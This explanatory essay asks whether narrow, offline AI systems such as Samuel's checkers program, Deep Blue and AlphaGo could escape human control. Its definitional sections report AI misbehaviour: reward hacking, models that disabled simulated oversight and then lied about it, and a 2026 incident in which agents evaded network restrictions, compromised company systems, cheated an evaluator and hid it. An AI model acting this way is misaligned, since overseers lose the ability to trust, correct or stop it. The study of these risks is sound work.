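# Narrow offline AI systems and loss of control: what generality, scale and network access each contribute

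## What narrow, offline and loss of control mean

A narrow artificial intelligence (AI) system does one job or a few closely related jobs, such as playing chess, ranking search results or steering a vacuum cleaner around a room. A general-purpose system, such as the large language models behind today's chatbots, does a wide range of tasks without being built for each one. "Loss of control" usually means that people can no longer foresee, stop or correct what an AI system does. The worry is about as old as computing. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with an advisory panel from over 30 countries and international organisations, traces it back to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener.

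Early AI programs were narrow, and most ran without a connection to an open network. The systems that cause concern now are general, very large, connected, and trusted with real work. These changes happened over roughly the same decades, so it is hard to tell which of them matters. If a 1950s checkers program could never have escaped its operators' control, the reason might be that it had no network connection, that it could only play checkers, that it was tiny, or that nobody had put it in charge of anything. Separating these explanations requires defining some terms, because "offline" and "loss of control" each have several meanings.

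### Tasks, objectives and scale

In their glossary, Bengio and colleagues define narrow AI as a system for one specific task or a few very similar ones, such as playing chess or classifying animal species. A typical chess program stores squares, pieces and legal moves. It has no representation of its operator, the electricity supply or any other machine, and this absence may matter as much as the single task. General-purpose AI performs a variety of tasks. For example, one language model can translate a letter, find the fault in a program and plan a holiday. Some systems are harder to classify. Many people would call AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of biological molecules, narrow, but Bengio and colleagues count it as general-purpose because researchers can adapt such models to related problems, such as how proteins interact.

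An objective is the score or goal that designers build or train a system to maximise. For a game-playing program, it might be one point for a win and none for a loss. Outside games, designers can seldom write down exactly what they want, so they use an approximation, and a system can score well on it without doing what they intended. Researchers call this specification gaming, or reward hacking. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at giving correct ones.

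An agent is a system that chooses and carries out a sequence of actions toward a goal, such as a program that is told to book a flight, compares fares on several sites and pays. By this broad definition, a chess program is also an agent within its game. People now generally use the term more narrowly, for systems that have tools and an environment to act on, and that act with little or no human oversight.

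Training compute, the usual measure of a model's scale, is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). If a thousand chips each perform 10¹⁴ operations a second and run for a million seconds, about twelve days, the total is 10³ × 10¹⁴ × 10⁶ = 10²³ FLOP. Some laws cover models based on their training compute.

None of these properties implies the others. A program that ranks web pages is narrow but connected to the internet, and a general-purpose model with published parameters can run offline on a laptop.

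### Four degrees of connection

Strictly, a system is offline when it runs without a connection to any outside network. Of the two kinds of machine this covers, the more confined is a sealed computer whose operator types in a problem and reads the answer. If the answer is a chess move, a person still has to move the piece and can refuse to do so.

A robot with its own sensors and motors may also have no network link, but it can act on its surroundings without a person carrying out its output. In *Autonomy, Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) notes that autonomous robots operate by interacting with their surroundings, which raises the separate questions of how people can keep effective control of a robot's functioning and how they can foresee the consequences of using it. A robot's surroundings can be complex even when it is offline, and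 the ICRC argues that the need for direct human control grows with the complexity of the task and the surroundings.

A program can also run on a distant computer, connected by a line that carries only its task. This falls between being offline and having open network access. For example, a chess machine in another city might receive the opponent's moves by telephone and send back its own. A typical chess position allows about 35 legal moves, so each reply carries about five bits of information (log₂ 35 ≈ 5.1), and the machine can affect the far end only through its choice of move. That limit holds only as long as the equipment or person at the far end accepts nothing but moves, since the line itself could usually carry much more.

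Open network access is the ability to send messages to outside computers and people, and to act on them. A language-model agent with a web browser and an email account has it. Developers often try to withhold this access by running a system in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what the system can reach, for example by blocking the internet or parts of the file system. The system's actual access can still differ from what the developers intended. In its September 2026 brief *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly set up, reports that agents in cybersecurity training and tests at OpenAI got around their network restrictions between May and July of that year. The agents then compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, another AI company, without a human directing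 the individual steps.

### What counts as losing control

Bengio and colleagues offer the closest thing to an official definition of loss of control. They describe scenarios in which general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either impossible or extremely costly. They define control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, including by adjusting or halting it. They focus on "active" loss of control, where the system's own behaviour undermines human control, rather than "passive" loss of control, where people come to rely on AI so heavily for decisions that they gradually lose control.

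This definition sets a high bar for harm, since it excludes failures that engineers can repair within hours. It also covers only general-purpose systems, so a chess computer could never be an example. That suits an assessment of general-purpose AI, but anyone asking whether narrow systems can escape control needs a definition that does not exclude them. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, has the same restriction. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, uses a definition that covers any autonomous AI system, narrow or general, that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop.

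Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, compared definitions of loss of control and found no consensus. Some require a machine more intelligent than people, and others only a "sufficiently capable" one. Some treat the loss as permanent. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is much broader and includes a system that deviates from its operators' rules or works outside its intended scope, which, read literally, might cover a misbehaving household robot. Stix and colleagues propose grading events by severity and by how hard they are to interrupt. "Deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult to contain. "Strict" loss of control is the extreme, such as human extinction. This grading is useful for narrow machines because it can include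 small failures without treating them as catastrophes.

All these definitions take for granted what control is. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as being able to set plausibly attainable goals and then achieve them reliably. An outcome that was certain anyway, such as the sunrise, does not count, and neither does one reached by luck, such as winning the lottery. The "entity" is whoever sets the goals, which may be a person, a company or a looser group, and the "system" is whatever the entity uses to reach them.

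Control then depends on four things, which can be illustrated by a family that wants its house at 20 degrees. The family must be able to set the temperature and change it later. The heating needs a working control loop, in which a thermometer senses, a thermostat decides and a boiler intervenes, over and over. It also needs enough capacity to cope with whatever disturbs it, which cyberneticists call requisite variety. A boiler too small for a hard winter lacks this. Finally, the goals of the parts must fit the goal of the whole, and they don't if an installer has tuned the thermostat to save fuel regardless of comfort. Control can fail at each of these points, for example if the thermometer reports late or the correction comes at the wrong moment.

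Chin and colleagues stress that, under this definition, people can lose control without any AI system gaining it. Courts overwhelmed by AI-generated fake evidence have lost some control, even though no AI system is deciding cases. They conclude that AI far below superintelligence can cause such losses, and that the potential for them has existed for a long time. The definition is useful for questions about simple machines because it requires no minimum level of intelligence. But it also covers cases without AI, such as a power cut that leaves a family unable to control the temperature of their house, so it cannot by itself identify what, if anything, is peculiar to AI.

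### Three different failures

The competing definitions involve three failures that are often all called loss of control, but a system can show any one of them without the others.

People may be unable to foresee what a system does. Bengio and colleagues recount how researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game where the coin always lay in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It had learned a goal that worked in training but failed outside it. People could still switch the game off. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) says loss of control begins when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system, and argues that nobody can reliably control actions that nobody can predict. But much depends on how wide the range of possible surprises is.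 The programmer of a strong chess program, for example, often cannot predict its next move but knows it will be a legal move on a chessboard.

Stopping a system in time is a separate problem, and an attempt can fail even if the system doesn't resist. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), a safety-engineering hazard analysis, lists some of the ways. The path between controller and machine may be broken. The stop command may need the cooperation of the process it is meant to end, so a hung process can delay the stop indefinitely. A second controller may have to relay the command, which takes time. The command may also arrive partway through an operation, after the destructive part and before the constructive one, and leave things worse than either finishing or never starting. Even without these faults, systems may act too fast for humans to stop them. *AI Loss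 of Control Incident Management* (2026) gives the example of many automated systems competing for a resource such as energy or financial liquidity and exhausting it before humans can step in.

In the remaining kind of failure, the system itself works against correction. It might give false information, conceal what it has done or resist shutdown. Bengio and colleagues report laboratory tests in which models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about doing so. This description concerns only outputs and their effects, and implies neither consciousness nor malice. People may be able to predict the resistance, but *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* points out that such a system is still harder to recover from than one that merely surprises them. *AI Loss of Control Incident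 Management* recommends something like a circuit breaker for accidental failures and a response that can escalate for an adversarial system.

The evidence on how close current systems come to this has changed within a year. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control in their severe sense. In September, after the events at OpenAI and Hugging Face, Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, said that three long-discussed conditions had now occurred together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The agents had cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. The Panel did not predict a severe loss of control, nor did it treat the successful end of the incident as proof that more capable agents would stay controllable.

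### Misuse and hijacking

Misuse is harm that a person does through a system that follows their instructions. A fraudster who has a language model write scam letters is still in control of the model. Bengio and colleagues therefore classify loss of control under malfunctions and treat malicious use separately.

Hijacking belongs with misuse, although it looks more like loss of control to the owner and can do the same damage. If an intruder takes over a household robot, its owner can no longer direct it and may not be able to stop it. But the robot still does what the intruder tells it, and Chin and colleagues would ask *who* is in control before asking whether control exists. Misuse could still end in a real loss of control if somebody deliberately built or instructed a system to escape human control.

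### Four candidate explanations

There are four possible explanations for how an AI system could lead to loss of control. The first is open network access, which lets a system reach other computers and people. Without it, a system has few ways to act and cannot move to other computers. The second is generality, on the argument that a system that represents only its task cannot represent its operators or their off switch, and so cannot plan around them. The third is scale, if enough training compute produces abilities that the designers neither planned nor predicted. The fourth is the powers and stakes of the deployment, which Stix and colleagues divide into deployment context, affordances and permissions. On this view, even a crude system is dangerous when it controls something important.

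All four explanations leave room for a badly chosen objective, but they differ over what turns one into a loss of control. The most capable agents of 2026 combine generality and scale, and often have network access and real authority, so on their own they are poor evidence for distinguishing between the explanations. Each of the following cases, starting with a 1959 checkers program, isolates one or two of these properties.

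## Samuel's checkers program and the dispute of 1960

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had a computer playing checkers (draughts) by 1952 and learning from its own games by 1955. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, counts his program among the world's first successful self-learning programs. It could only play checkers, had no network connection, and controlled no other equipment. Within a year of Samuel's published account, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, cited checkers programs of this kind as machines that had already escaped the full control of their makers. Samuel published a refutation four months later. He had documented his program in such detail that both men's claims can be checked against it.

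Samuel chose to make his program narrow. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), he described two approaches to machine learning. The first was to reward and punish a randomly connected network. Samuel thought this should lead to general-purpose learning machines, but that practical ones were a long way off. The second was to write a highly organised program that could learn only certain specific things. This was possible on existing computers, although a programmer would have to rewrite the program for each new use. Samuel took the second approach and chose a game because its rules are definite and its goal is clear, which is not true of many problems of economic importance. Checkers was still hard enough to be interesting, because exploring every line of play would mean considering about 10⁴⁰ moves, which would take 10²¹ centuries at three moves per nanosecond.

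### How the program chose a move

Samuel ran his 1959 experiments on an IBM 704, which stored data in 36-bit words. A checkerboard has 32 playable squares, so a single word could mark which squares held a certain kind of piece. Four words described a whole position, two for the side whose turn it was and two for the opponent. In each pair, one word marked the pieces that could move forward and the other marked those that could move backward. Kings can move both ways, so they appeared in both words.

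Samuel numbered the squares so that a step forward to the right always added four, which made moves quick to find. The program took a machine word whose bits marked the empty squares, shifted it by four places, and kept only the bits that matched a piece able to move forward. It found every such move on the board at once with four instructions. Finding all the moves in a position took 2.6 milliseconds.

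The program then looked ahead at the positions that could follow each move, the possible replies, and so on. In the opening it normally looked at least three moves ahead, counting each side's turn as one move. It looked further if a capture was due or had just happened, or if an exchange was possible, because counting pieces halfway through an exchange is misleading. From the fifth move onward it continued only while there were captures to follow. It always stopped at 20 moves because it had no memory left for the sequence. Samuel usually limited the whole calculation to about 30 seconds.

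The program scored the positions where it stopped with a weighted sum:

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Each *f* compares the two sides on one feature of the position, such as how many squares their pieces can move to or how well they control the centre. Each *w* is the weight given to that feature. The most important feature in the sum was piece advantage, with a king worth 3 and an ordinary piece worth 2. A player who cannot move loses the game, so the program tested for that separately.

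The machine could not simply head for the position with the highest score, because the opponent would try to prevent it. Samuel used minimax, a procedure that works backward from the scored positions and assumes that the machine will always pick the highest score available and the opponent the lowest. The example below uses eight scores from his diagram. The machine can play A or B, the opponent has two replies to each, and the machine then moves again.

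| Machine's move | Opponent's reply | Scores the machine can then reach | Best of these for the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A1 | −10 or −20 | −10 |
| A | A2 | −70 or −100 | −70 |
| B | B1 | +3 or +7 | +7 |
| B | B2 | +15 or −5 | +15 |

The opponent would answer A with A2, which leaves the machine at −70, and B with B1, which leaves it at +7. The program therefore plays B and scores the current position at +7. The highest score in the tree is +15, but the machine can reach it only if the opponent makes a mistake.

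### Two kinds of learning

Samuel's simpler method was rote learning. The program saved positions from its games on magnetic tape, along with the scores that minimax had given them. When a saved position turned up at the end of a later three-move search, its stored score was already based on three further moves, so the program was in effect looking six moves ahead. It could save the new score too and build on it later. To keep the tape short, the program gave each position an age, halved the age whenever the position proved useful, and deleted positions that grew too old. By 1959 the tape held about 53,000 positions. The program played very good openings and recognised most won and lost endings well in advance, but its middle game had hardly improved. Samuel rated it a better-than-average novice.

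The other method, which Samuel called generalization, changed the weights. If the program scored a position at +4, and a search after its move and the opponent's reply gave +10, the earlier score was probably too low. The program then gave more weight to the features that had raised that score. If the later score was lower, it gave them less. Samuel was training the program to make its current score match the one it would reach a few moves later, an idea researchers later named temporal-difference learning. The program also chose which features to use. Samuel supplied a list of 38 besides piece advantage, with 16 in use at any time, and the program regularly replaced the least useful one with another from the list.

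The program practiced by playing against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights during the game, while Beta's stayed fixed. If Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's weights. If Alpha failed three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero to get it out of a probable dead end.

Learning was fast but erratic. In the first 28 games Alpha won 16 and lost 12, and its play went from extremely poor to what people described as better than average. At least 20 features held the largest weight at some point, and two returned to the top with their signs reversed, so the program now treated as a disadvantage what it had earlier treated as an advantage. Samuel found several causes, including bad play by opponents that misled the program, and made corrections. In the next 28 games Alpha won 18, lost four and drew six.

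### Mistakes in the score

Several of Samuel's problems came from the score. For example, two kings against one is a win from almost any position, so every available move would lead to a winning score, and the program had no basis for choosing the one that finished the game. Samuel solved this by shrinking the score slightly for each move of delay. The program then chose moves that won sooner when it was ahead and moves that delayed a loss when it was behind.

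In a footnote, Samuel pointed out a loophole in the weight-learning method. The method adjusted the weights so that the present score would agree with a later one, and a feature that never changes would achieve this perfectly. For example, the program could count the squares on the board, get the same number every time, and meet the target without playing any better. Samuel closed the loophole by making piece advantage a permanent part of the score that the program could not alter. This is an early description of what could have become specification gaming, which researchers have since seen in many working systems.

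His best-known example is even simpler. One term in the program counted having more pieces than the opponent as good. If the programmer reversed the sign of that term, Samuel wrote, the program would play "give-away" checkers, in which a player tries to lose pieces, and learning could only make it better at losing them. The search and the learning would work exactly as before. Because the sign was part of the definition of the task, nothing inside the program could reveal the mistake, and only someone who knew what the programmer had wanted could detect it.

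### Switches, cards, lights and a printer

The program had very little contact with the world. Opponents entered their moves through switches on the computer's console or on punched cards. The program checked that the move was legal, calculated its reply, showed it on the console lights and printed it. It also printed a notice when it found a forced win, and conceded when it found that it would lose. It could read and write its own magnetic tapes and follow recorded games from cards or tape, but it could not move a piece on a real board.

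People could change the program much more easily than it could affect anything outside itself. Samuel stored each search-depth setting in a single word of memory, which he could change by hand at any time. If the learning went wrong, he could restore an earlier state. Machine-room operators ran the computer for him at all hours.

In a later match, the program played a human opponent by post. He typed each of his moves on a postcard and mailed it to IBM's research centre in Yorktown Heights, New York. The post served as a slow channel that carried only moves, which is more contact than complete isolation but less than open network access.

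### How well it played

Samuel reported that after eight to ten hours of machine play, the program could play better than he could. Samuel was not an expert player, and the program's reputation soon far exceeded its ability. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reprints an account by Jonathan Schaeffer, who later built Chinook, a much stronger checkers program. In 1962 Samuel's program beat Robert Nealey, whom IBM called a former Connecticut champion and one of the country's foremost players, but Nealey did not win the state title until 1966. Chinook's analysis shows that the game was level until Nealey gave away a king on his 16th move. The program later made a blunder that should have allowed a draw, but Nealey missed it.

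Nealey won the postal rematch the following year, with one win and five draws. In 1966 Samuel took the program to the world championship match, where it played four games against each of the two contenders, Walter Hellman and Derek Oldbury, and lost all eight. According to the Stanford Computer Science Department's *Professor Arthur Samuel*, Samuel kept working on the program until others outclassed it in the 1970s. Its exaggerated reputation lasted longer. Schaeffer quotes a 1979 book that called an improved version "virtually unbeatable", and in 1992 an official at a Canadian funding agency explained the rejection of a checkers proposal by asking whether Samuel hadn't solved the game thirty years earlier.

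### Wiener's argument

Wiener taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He objected to the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it, which many took to mean that a machine must always remain open to human interference. Wiener thought checkers programs already showed otherwise. After 10 to 20 hours of play, they could beat their programmers, using tactics and even weights that the programmers had not foreseen. He wrote that they therefore "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers.

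Speed made this more serious, because people might be able to understand everything a machine did but only when it was too late. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because the nerves do not report the position of the limbs. An operator may likewise have a working off switch and not know when to use it. He also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Six months is long enough to notice a problem, so the fault in this example is that nobody was checking. In both cases, information reaches the person in charge more slowly than the damage builds up, which would be a failure of sensing in Chin and colleagues' account of control.

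Wiener's most alarming example was nuclear war. He expected governments to use learning machines to decide when to launch weapons. Nobody could train such a machine on real nuclear wars, so it would have to learn from a war game with rules for scoring victory. If those rules differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points in a way that destroyed the country. He concluded that people who use a machine they cannot interrupt had "better be quite sure" that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire.

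Both the war machine and the checkers program search for moves that raise a score and learn from practice games. To cause a disaster, the war machine would need a badly chosen score, control of weapons, and enough speed or secrecy to keep people from stepping in. It would not need to be general, large or connected to an open network. Of the four explanations for loss of control, Wiener's example best fits the one based on powers and stakes. The checkers program showed that a learning machine could surprise its maker, but it could not show that such a disaster was likely, because nobody had given it any powers.

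### Samuel's reply

Samuel's answer appeared in *Science* in September 1960. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces its main claims. Samuel wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will, and that nothing comes out of it that was not put in, apart from the occasional malfunction. He argued that its apparent intentions are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by the programmer's rules, and that it can do nothing until someone has told it how to proceed. In his view, to believe otherwise was either to believe in magic or to believe that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

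The give-away example supports Samuel. A program that learns to lose its pieces is doing exactly what the sign in its score specifies; it has not rebelled or formed a wish of its own. Even when the program looked most purposeful, as when it dragged out a losing game, it was following a rule Samuel had written for that situation.

But Samuel seems to have conceded more than he noticed with his phrase "subsidiary intentions". He told the program how to adjust its weights, not what the weights should be. The program also had to choose 16 features from a list of 38. There are about 22 billion ways to do that, even before assigning any weights, and he could not have said in advance which one it would settle on. Wiener made much the same point in *God and Golem, Inc* (preface dated August 1963). In one sense the designer had built in the machine's intelligence, but he had not foreseen all of its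 new habits. If he had, he should have beaten it easily, yet for a while Samuel lost to his program fairly consistently. Wiener conceded that Samuel was able to win again after some more instruction and practice.

The genie comparison also fails to address part of Wiener's argument. Wiener did tell stories about magic, including one about a genie that decides to kill the man who frees it, but he used them to warn that magic grants wishes literally. In "The Monkey's Paw", a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death. The machine in Wiener's war game likewise needs no will to cause a disaster. It could carry out its instructions perfectly and still cause one because of what they left out. Even if every goal came from a programmer, the programmer could have chosen the wrong one.

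Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called artificial intelligence "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener had developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, that his fears had turned out largely unjustified, and that people who shared them were blaming the computer for human failings. The two were closer on blame than Samuel's tone suggests. Wiener had written in 1952 that the dangers of machines came from human stupidity rather than from any independent will, and he later criticised people who hand a dangerous decision to a machine to avoid answering for it. Samuel agreed with the 1952 statement in his 1981 comments. They still disagreed about whether a machine that faithfully carries out a human mistake is dangerous enough to worry about.

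### Who was right about this program

Samuel and Wiener were each partly right about whether people could foresee what the program would do. Samuel could not predict its moves or its weights, and his own records of features rising, falling and changing sign support Wiener. But, as with a chess program, the surprises were confined to legal moves, and the program could only report them on the lights and the printer. Unpredictability alone does not mean loss of control, since dice are unpredictable too. Wiener's point is still important because the program's surprises, unlike those of dice, tended to help it win. That matters a great deal if winning can hurt somebody, though in checkers the opponent only lost some pieces.

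Samuel has the better case on whether people could stop the program. It waited for its opponent after each move, and the operators could switch the computer off at any time. Wiener's worry about speed applies, on a small scale, to the hours when the program played itself. At 30 seconds a move, ten hours allows 1,200 moves, or nearly 18 games of average length. About 20 moves in each game changed the weights, so the program would make roughly 350 changes that nobody approved individually. A programming error also kept Beta from receiving Alpha's weights during part of the second series, and games continued with the fault in place. People understood some of what was happening only afterwards, as Wiener said they would. They lost only computer time, and Samuel could restore an earlier version.

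Nothing in the record suggests that the program ever resisted correction. Wiener did not claim that it had, but he argued that complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together, and compared future machines to clever Greek slaves who came to dominate their Roman masters. Samuel's program is a small counterexample at the level of skill it reached, since it improved from extremely poor to better than average without becoming harder to switch off.

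Samuel's program, like a typical chess program, had no representation of its operators or its off switch. A faster computer would have let it examine more positions, and a network connection would have let it send its moves farther, but neither would have given it such a representation.

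## Deep Blue, and how chess and Go machines were connected

IBM built the chess computer Deep Blue to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. It lost its first match against him 4–2 in Philadelphia in February 1996 and won the second 3.5–2.5 in New York in May 1997. It had the fast hardware that Samuel lacked, and in the first match it exchanged moves over a long-distance link. The two matches are therefore a good test of what speed and a connection add to a machine that can only play a game.

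### The 1997 machine

*Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), a paper by the machine's three designers, describes the version that beat Kasparov. It ran on an IBM supercomputer with 30 processors, each of which controlled 16 chips made only for chess, 480 in all. Each chip contained an eight-by-eight grid of circuits representing the chessboard and could examine 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. The whole machine examined about 100 million positions a second when there were many forcing moves and close to 200 million when the game was quieter. It averaged 126 million in its longer searches against Kasparov.

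Like Samuel's program, Deep Blue used minimax to search ahead and scored positions by adding up the values of their features. Its chips could detect about 8,000 features, compared with the 39 that Samuel's program could draw on. To score a rook, for example, a chip looked up a value that depended on what blocked the rook's file (its column of squares), whether a pawn of the same colour stood there, and how close the file was to the centre. A rook near the enemy king earned extra points, which shrank as pieces left the board.

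Samuel's program adjusted its own weights, but people set most of Deep Blue's by hand. Automated tools helped in two places. One tool showed that the designers had set the weights too low for the pawns sheltering a king.

The machine also held a large store of chess knowledge on its own disks, so it did not need to consult anything outside. Joel Benjamin and other grandmasters had compiled an opening book of about 4,000 positions. For openings outside the book, the program used a database of 700,000 grandmaster games to give a bonus to moves that strong players had chosen often, played recently or won with. Endgame tables covered every position with five or fewer pieces and some with six, and recorded whether each was lost.

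### From the board to the operator's hand

During a game, a member of the IBM team sat opposite Kasparov and typed his moves into a computer terminal. After each move, the program first checked whether the new position was in its opening book. If it wasn't, the master processor adjusted the feature values to suit the position and loaded them into the chips.

The search went through three layers. The master searched the first few moves and passed the resulting positions to the other processors, which looked further and passed their own positions to the chips. In the middle of a game, a chip usually searched another four or five moves, counting each side's turn as one, and then followed any captures and important checks. The scores went back up through the same layers. A three-minute search covered every line of play about 12 moves deep and followed forcing lines much further. For a smaller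 version of the machine, the designers estimated that these lines could reach as many as 40 moves.

The players had two hours for their first 40 moves, an average of three minutes a move. At 126 million positions a second, Deep Blue could search about 23 billion positions in that time. The program normally stopped searching when it reached its time target. If the score of the best move it had found had just dropped sharply, it could continue for up to about a third of the time left on its clock. The operator then read the chosen move from the terminal and made it on the board.

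In *Show Time!* (Princeton University Press), the opening chapter of his book on Deep Blue, Feng-hsiung Hsu writes that he and his colleagues acted "merely as extensions of Deep Blue" during the games. That was true of the moves, but Chabris explains in *The Last Human Champion?* that the operator's team decided when to resign and how to answer a draw offer. When Kasparov offered a draw in the fifth game of the 1996 match, Hsu telephoned his colleagues from the board. They declined, partly because they wanted to learn more about the machine, and Deep Blue lost. Murray Campbell told Horgan, in *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*, that the program itself never accepts draws.

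### What it had no means of representing

Almost all the features that Campbell and colleagues list describe pieces and squares. The program also tracked recent positions, to detect repetition, and the time left on its clock. Its closest thing to a representation of its opponent was a setting called "contempt", which raised or lowered the score of a draw depending on who was playing and how the match stood. The setting contained nothing about Kasparov as a person who could become tired or suspicious.

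Deep Blue had no representation of the room, its operator, IBM or its power supply, so it could neither report on them nor plan around them. Its search covered only sequences of legal chess moves. It could not consider a future in which somebody switched the computer off, or choose a move because it made this less likely. An impending power failure would not have changed the score of any move. The same limitation helped it play chess. Campbell told Horgan, "You can't bluff it," and when Kasparov launched a desperate attack late in the first game of 1996, the machine calculated that it could ignore the threat.

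Deep Blue's designers could predict its play even less well than Samuel could predict his program's. Chabris reports that they could read every line of the program but could rarely predict its move in a given position. The processors worked in parallel and their timing varied, so the machine might even select a different move when given the same position twice. After a search of some 20 billion positions, it printed only its predicted main line of play. But people could still stop it at any time and change the program between games. The practical difficulty was keeping it running, since shortly before the 1996 match it still tended to fail about once every four hours.

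Comparing Deep Blue with its predecessors shows what more speed did for this kind of machine. The speeds below come from Campbell and colleagues.

| Machine | First played | Positions per second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChipTest | 1986 | 50,000, later 400,000 | Won the 1987 computer chess championship |
| Deep Thought | 1988 | 700,000 to 2 million | First machine to beat a grandmaster in a tournament |
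| Deep Thought 2 | 1991 | 4 to 7 million | Beat the Danish national team 3–1 |
| Deep Blue, first version | 1996 | 50 to 100 million | Lost to Kasparov 4–2 |
| Deep Blue, second version | 1997 | 100 to 200 million | Beat Kasparov 3.5–2.5 |

The machines' speed rose as much as 4,000-fold in eleven years, and they became far better at chess but still could do nothing else. Speed alone was not enough even for chess. In 1985, Hsu had calculated that a thousandfold increase might produce a machine of world-champion class. The 1996 version was faster than the machine he had imagined, but it lost. The team then doubled the speed again but spent most of its effort on how the machine scored positions.

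This is good evidence that a larger search does not widen what a narrow program represents. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of more training compute, because Deep Blue's designers fixed in advance which features its chips could recognise. A system that learns features from data might acquire some that nobody planned.

### Where the machines were

Deep Blue played its 1996 match against Kasparov over a remote connection from another state. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *This week in Philly history, a man and a computer face off* (2025), an IBM scientist at the board used a desktop computer to send Kasparov's moves to Deep Blue in a New York laboratory and receive its replies. Borchers's *Checkmate in 37 moves* also describes the machine as connected from New York. *Kasparov vs. DEEP BLUE*, Popyack's (1996) eyewitness account of the first game, mentions only a terminal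 beside Hsu that was connected to the machine. Three weeks after the match, Horgan interviewed the team at IBM's research centre in Yorktown Heights, where Deep Blue occupied a room elsewhere in the building.

IBM seems to have brought Deep Blue to the venue for the 1997 match. *Mind over Machine* (Hoekenga, 2007) places its two refrigerator-sized towers in a locked room down the hall from the game, on the 35th floor of a Manhattan office building. Two weeks after the match, Kasparov complained in *Time* magazine that IBM had arranged the venue for the machine's convenience, with air-conditioning systems and dozens of people looking after it (quoted in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997). A commenter on a CFA Institute page also recalls helping to load the machine onto a truck bound for New York City. However, *IBM Challenge Rematch*, a chess history page, says Deep Blue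 stayed in Yorktown Heights and only Kasparov was in the city. Kasparov's complaint is stronger evidence, since he was in the building and wrote so soon afterwards.

AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, was much farther from its opponent. In March 2016 it played Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, in Seoul while running on Google servers in the United States. A person in Seoul placed its stones on the board. Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016) records that it won four games to one. Business Insider's *Here's how much computing power Google DeepMind needed to beat Lee Sedol* gives the hardware as 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors. Those figures come from a paper published two months before the match, so the version that played Lee may have used different numbers of processors.

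### A line that carries moves

Deep Blue made 37 moves in the first game of its 1996 match. At about five bits a move, its entire output was about 190 bits, the equivalent of 24 characters of text. A Go board has 361 points, so a move there carries less than nine bits. AlphaGo's last game against Lee ran to 280 moves, half of them AlphaGo's, so its output was about 1,200 bits, or 150 characters. A short message would fit into either game, but neither program could compose one, because each chose its moves only for their effect on the game.

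The 1996 link let Deep Blue play a more distant opponent but gave it no new power to act. In Philadelphia, an operator moved the pieces for a machine in Yorktown Heights. An operator also moved them in Manhattan, where the machine may have been down the hall. If IBM did bring it there, the two matches are close to an experiment, because the connection changed while the type of program and its job stayed the same.

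The desktop computer in Philadelphia could presumably have received other kinds of data, but Deep Blue could produce only chess moves. The same cable would need much more careful guarding if it were connected to a general-purpose agent.

People did worry that someone was breaking the rules of the match, but they suspected the humans rather than the machine. According to Borchers, Kasparov first suspected human intervention after Deep Blue's 23rd move in the first game of 1996. He raised the suspicion publicly in 1997, after losing the second game. He had offered a pawn that he expected any computer to take, but Deep Blue instead made a quiet bishop move that he thought only the best human players could find. At a press conference, he compared the game to Diego Maradona's handball goal against England in the 1986 World Cup.

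Schaeffer and Plaat, two computer scientists who worked on games, thought the explanation was obvious. Deep Blue had first preferred a queen move that won material, but the move's score fell when a deeper search showed that Kasparov would get good play in return. It therefore searched for about 15 minutes instead of the usual three, and found that the bishop move kept the gains without allowing him that play. Kasparov also could not understand how a machine that played so well had later allowed him a draw, which he missed when he resigned. The drawing line lay a few moves beyond the depth of Deep Blue's search.

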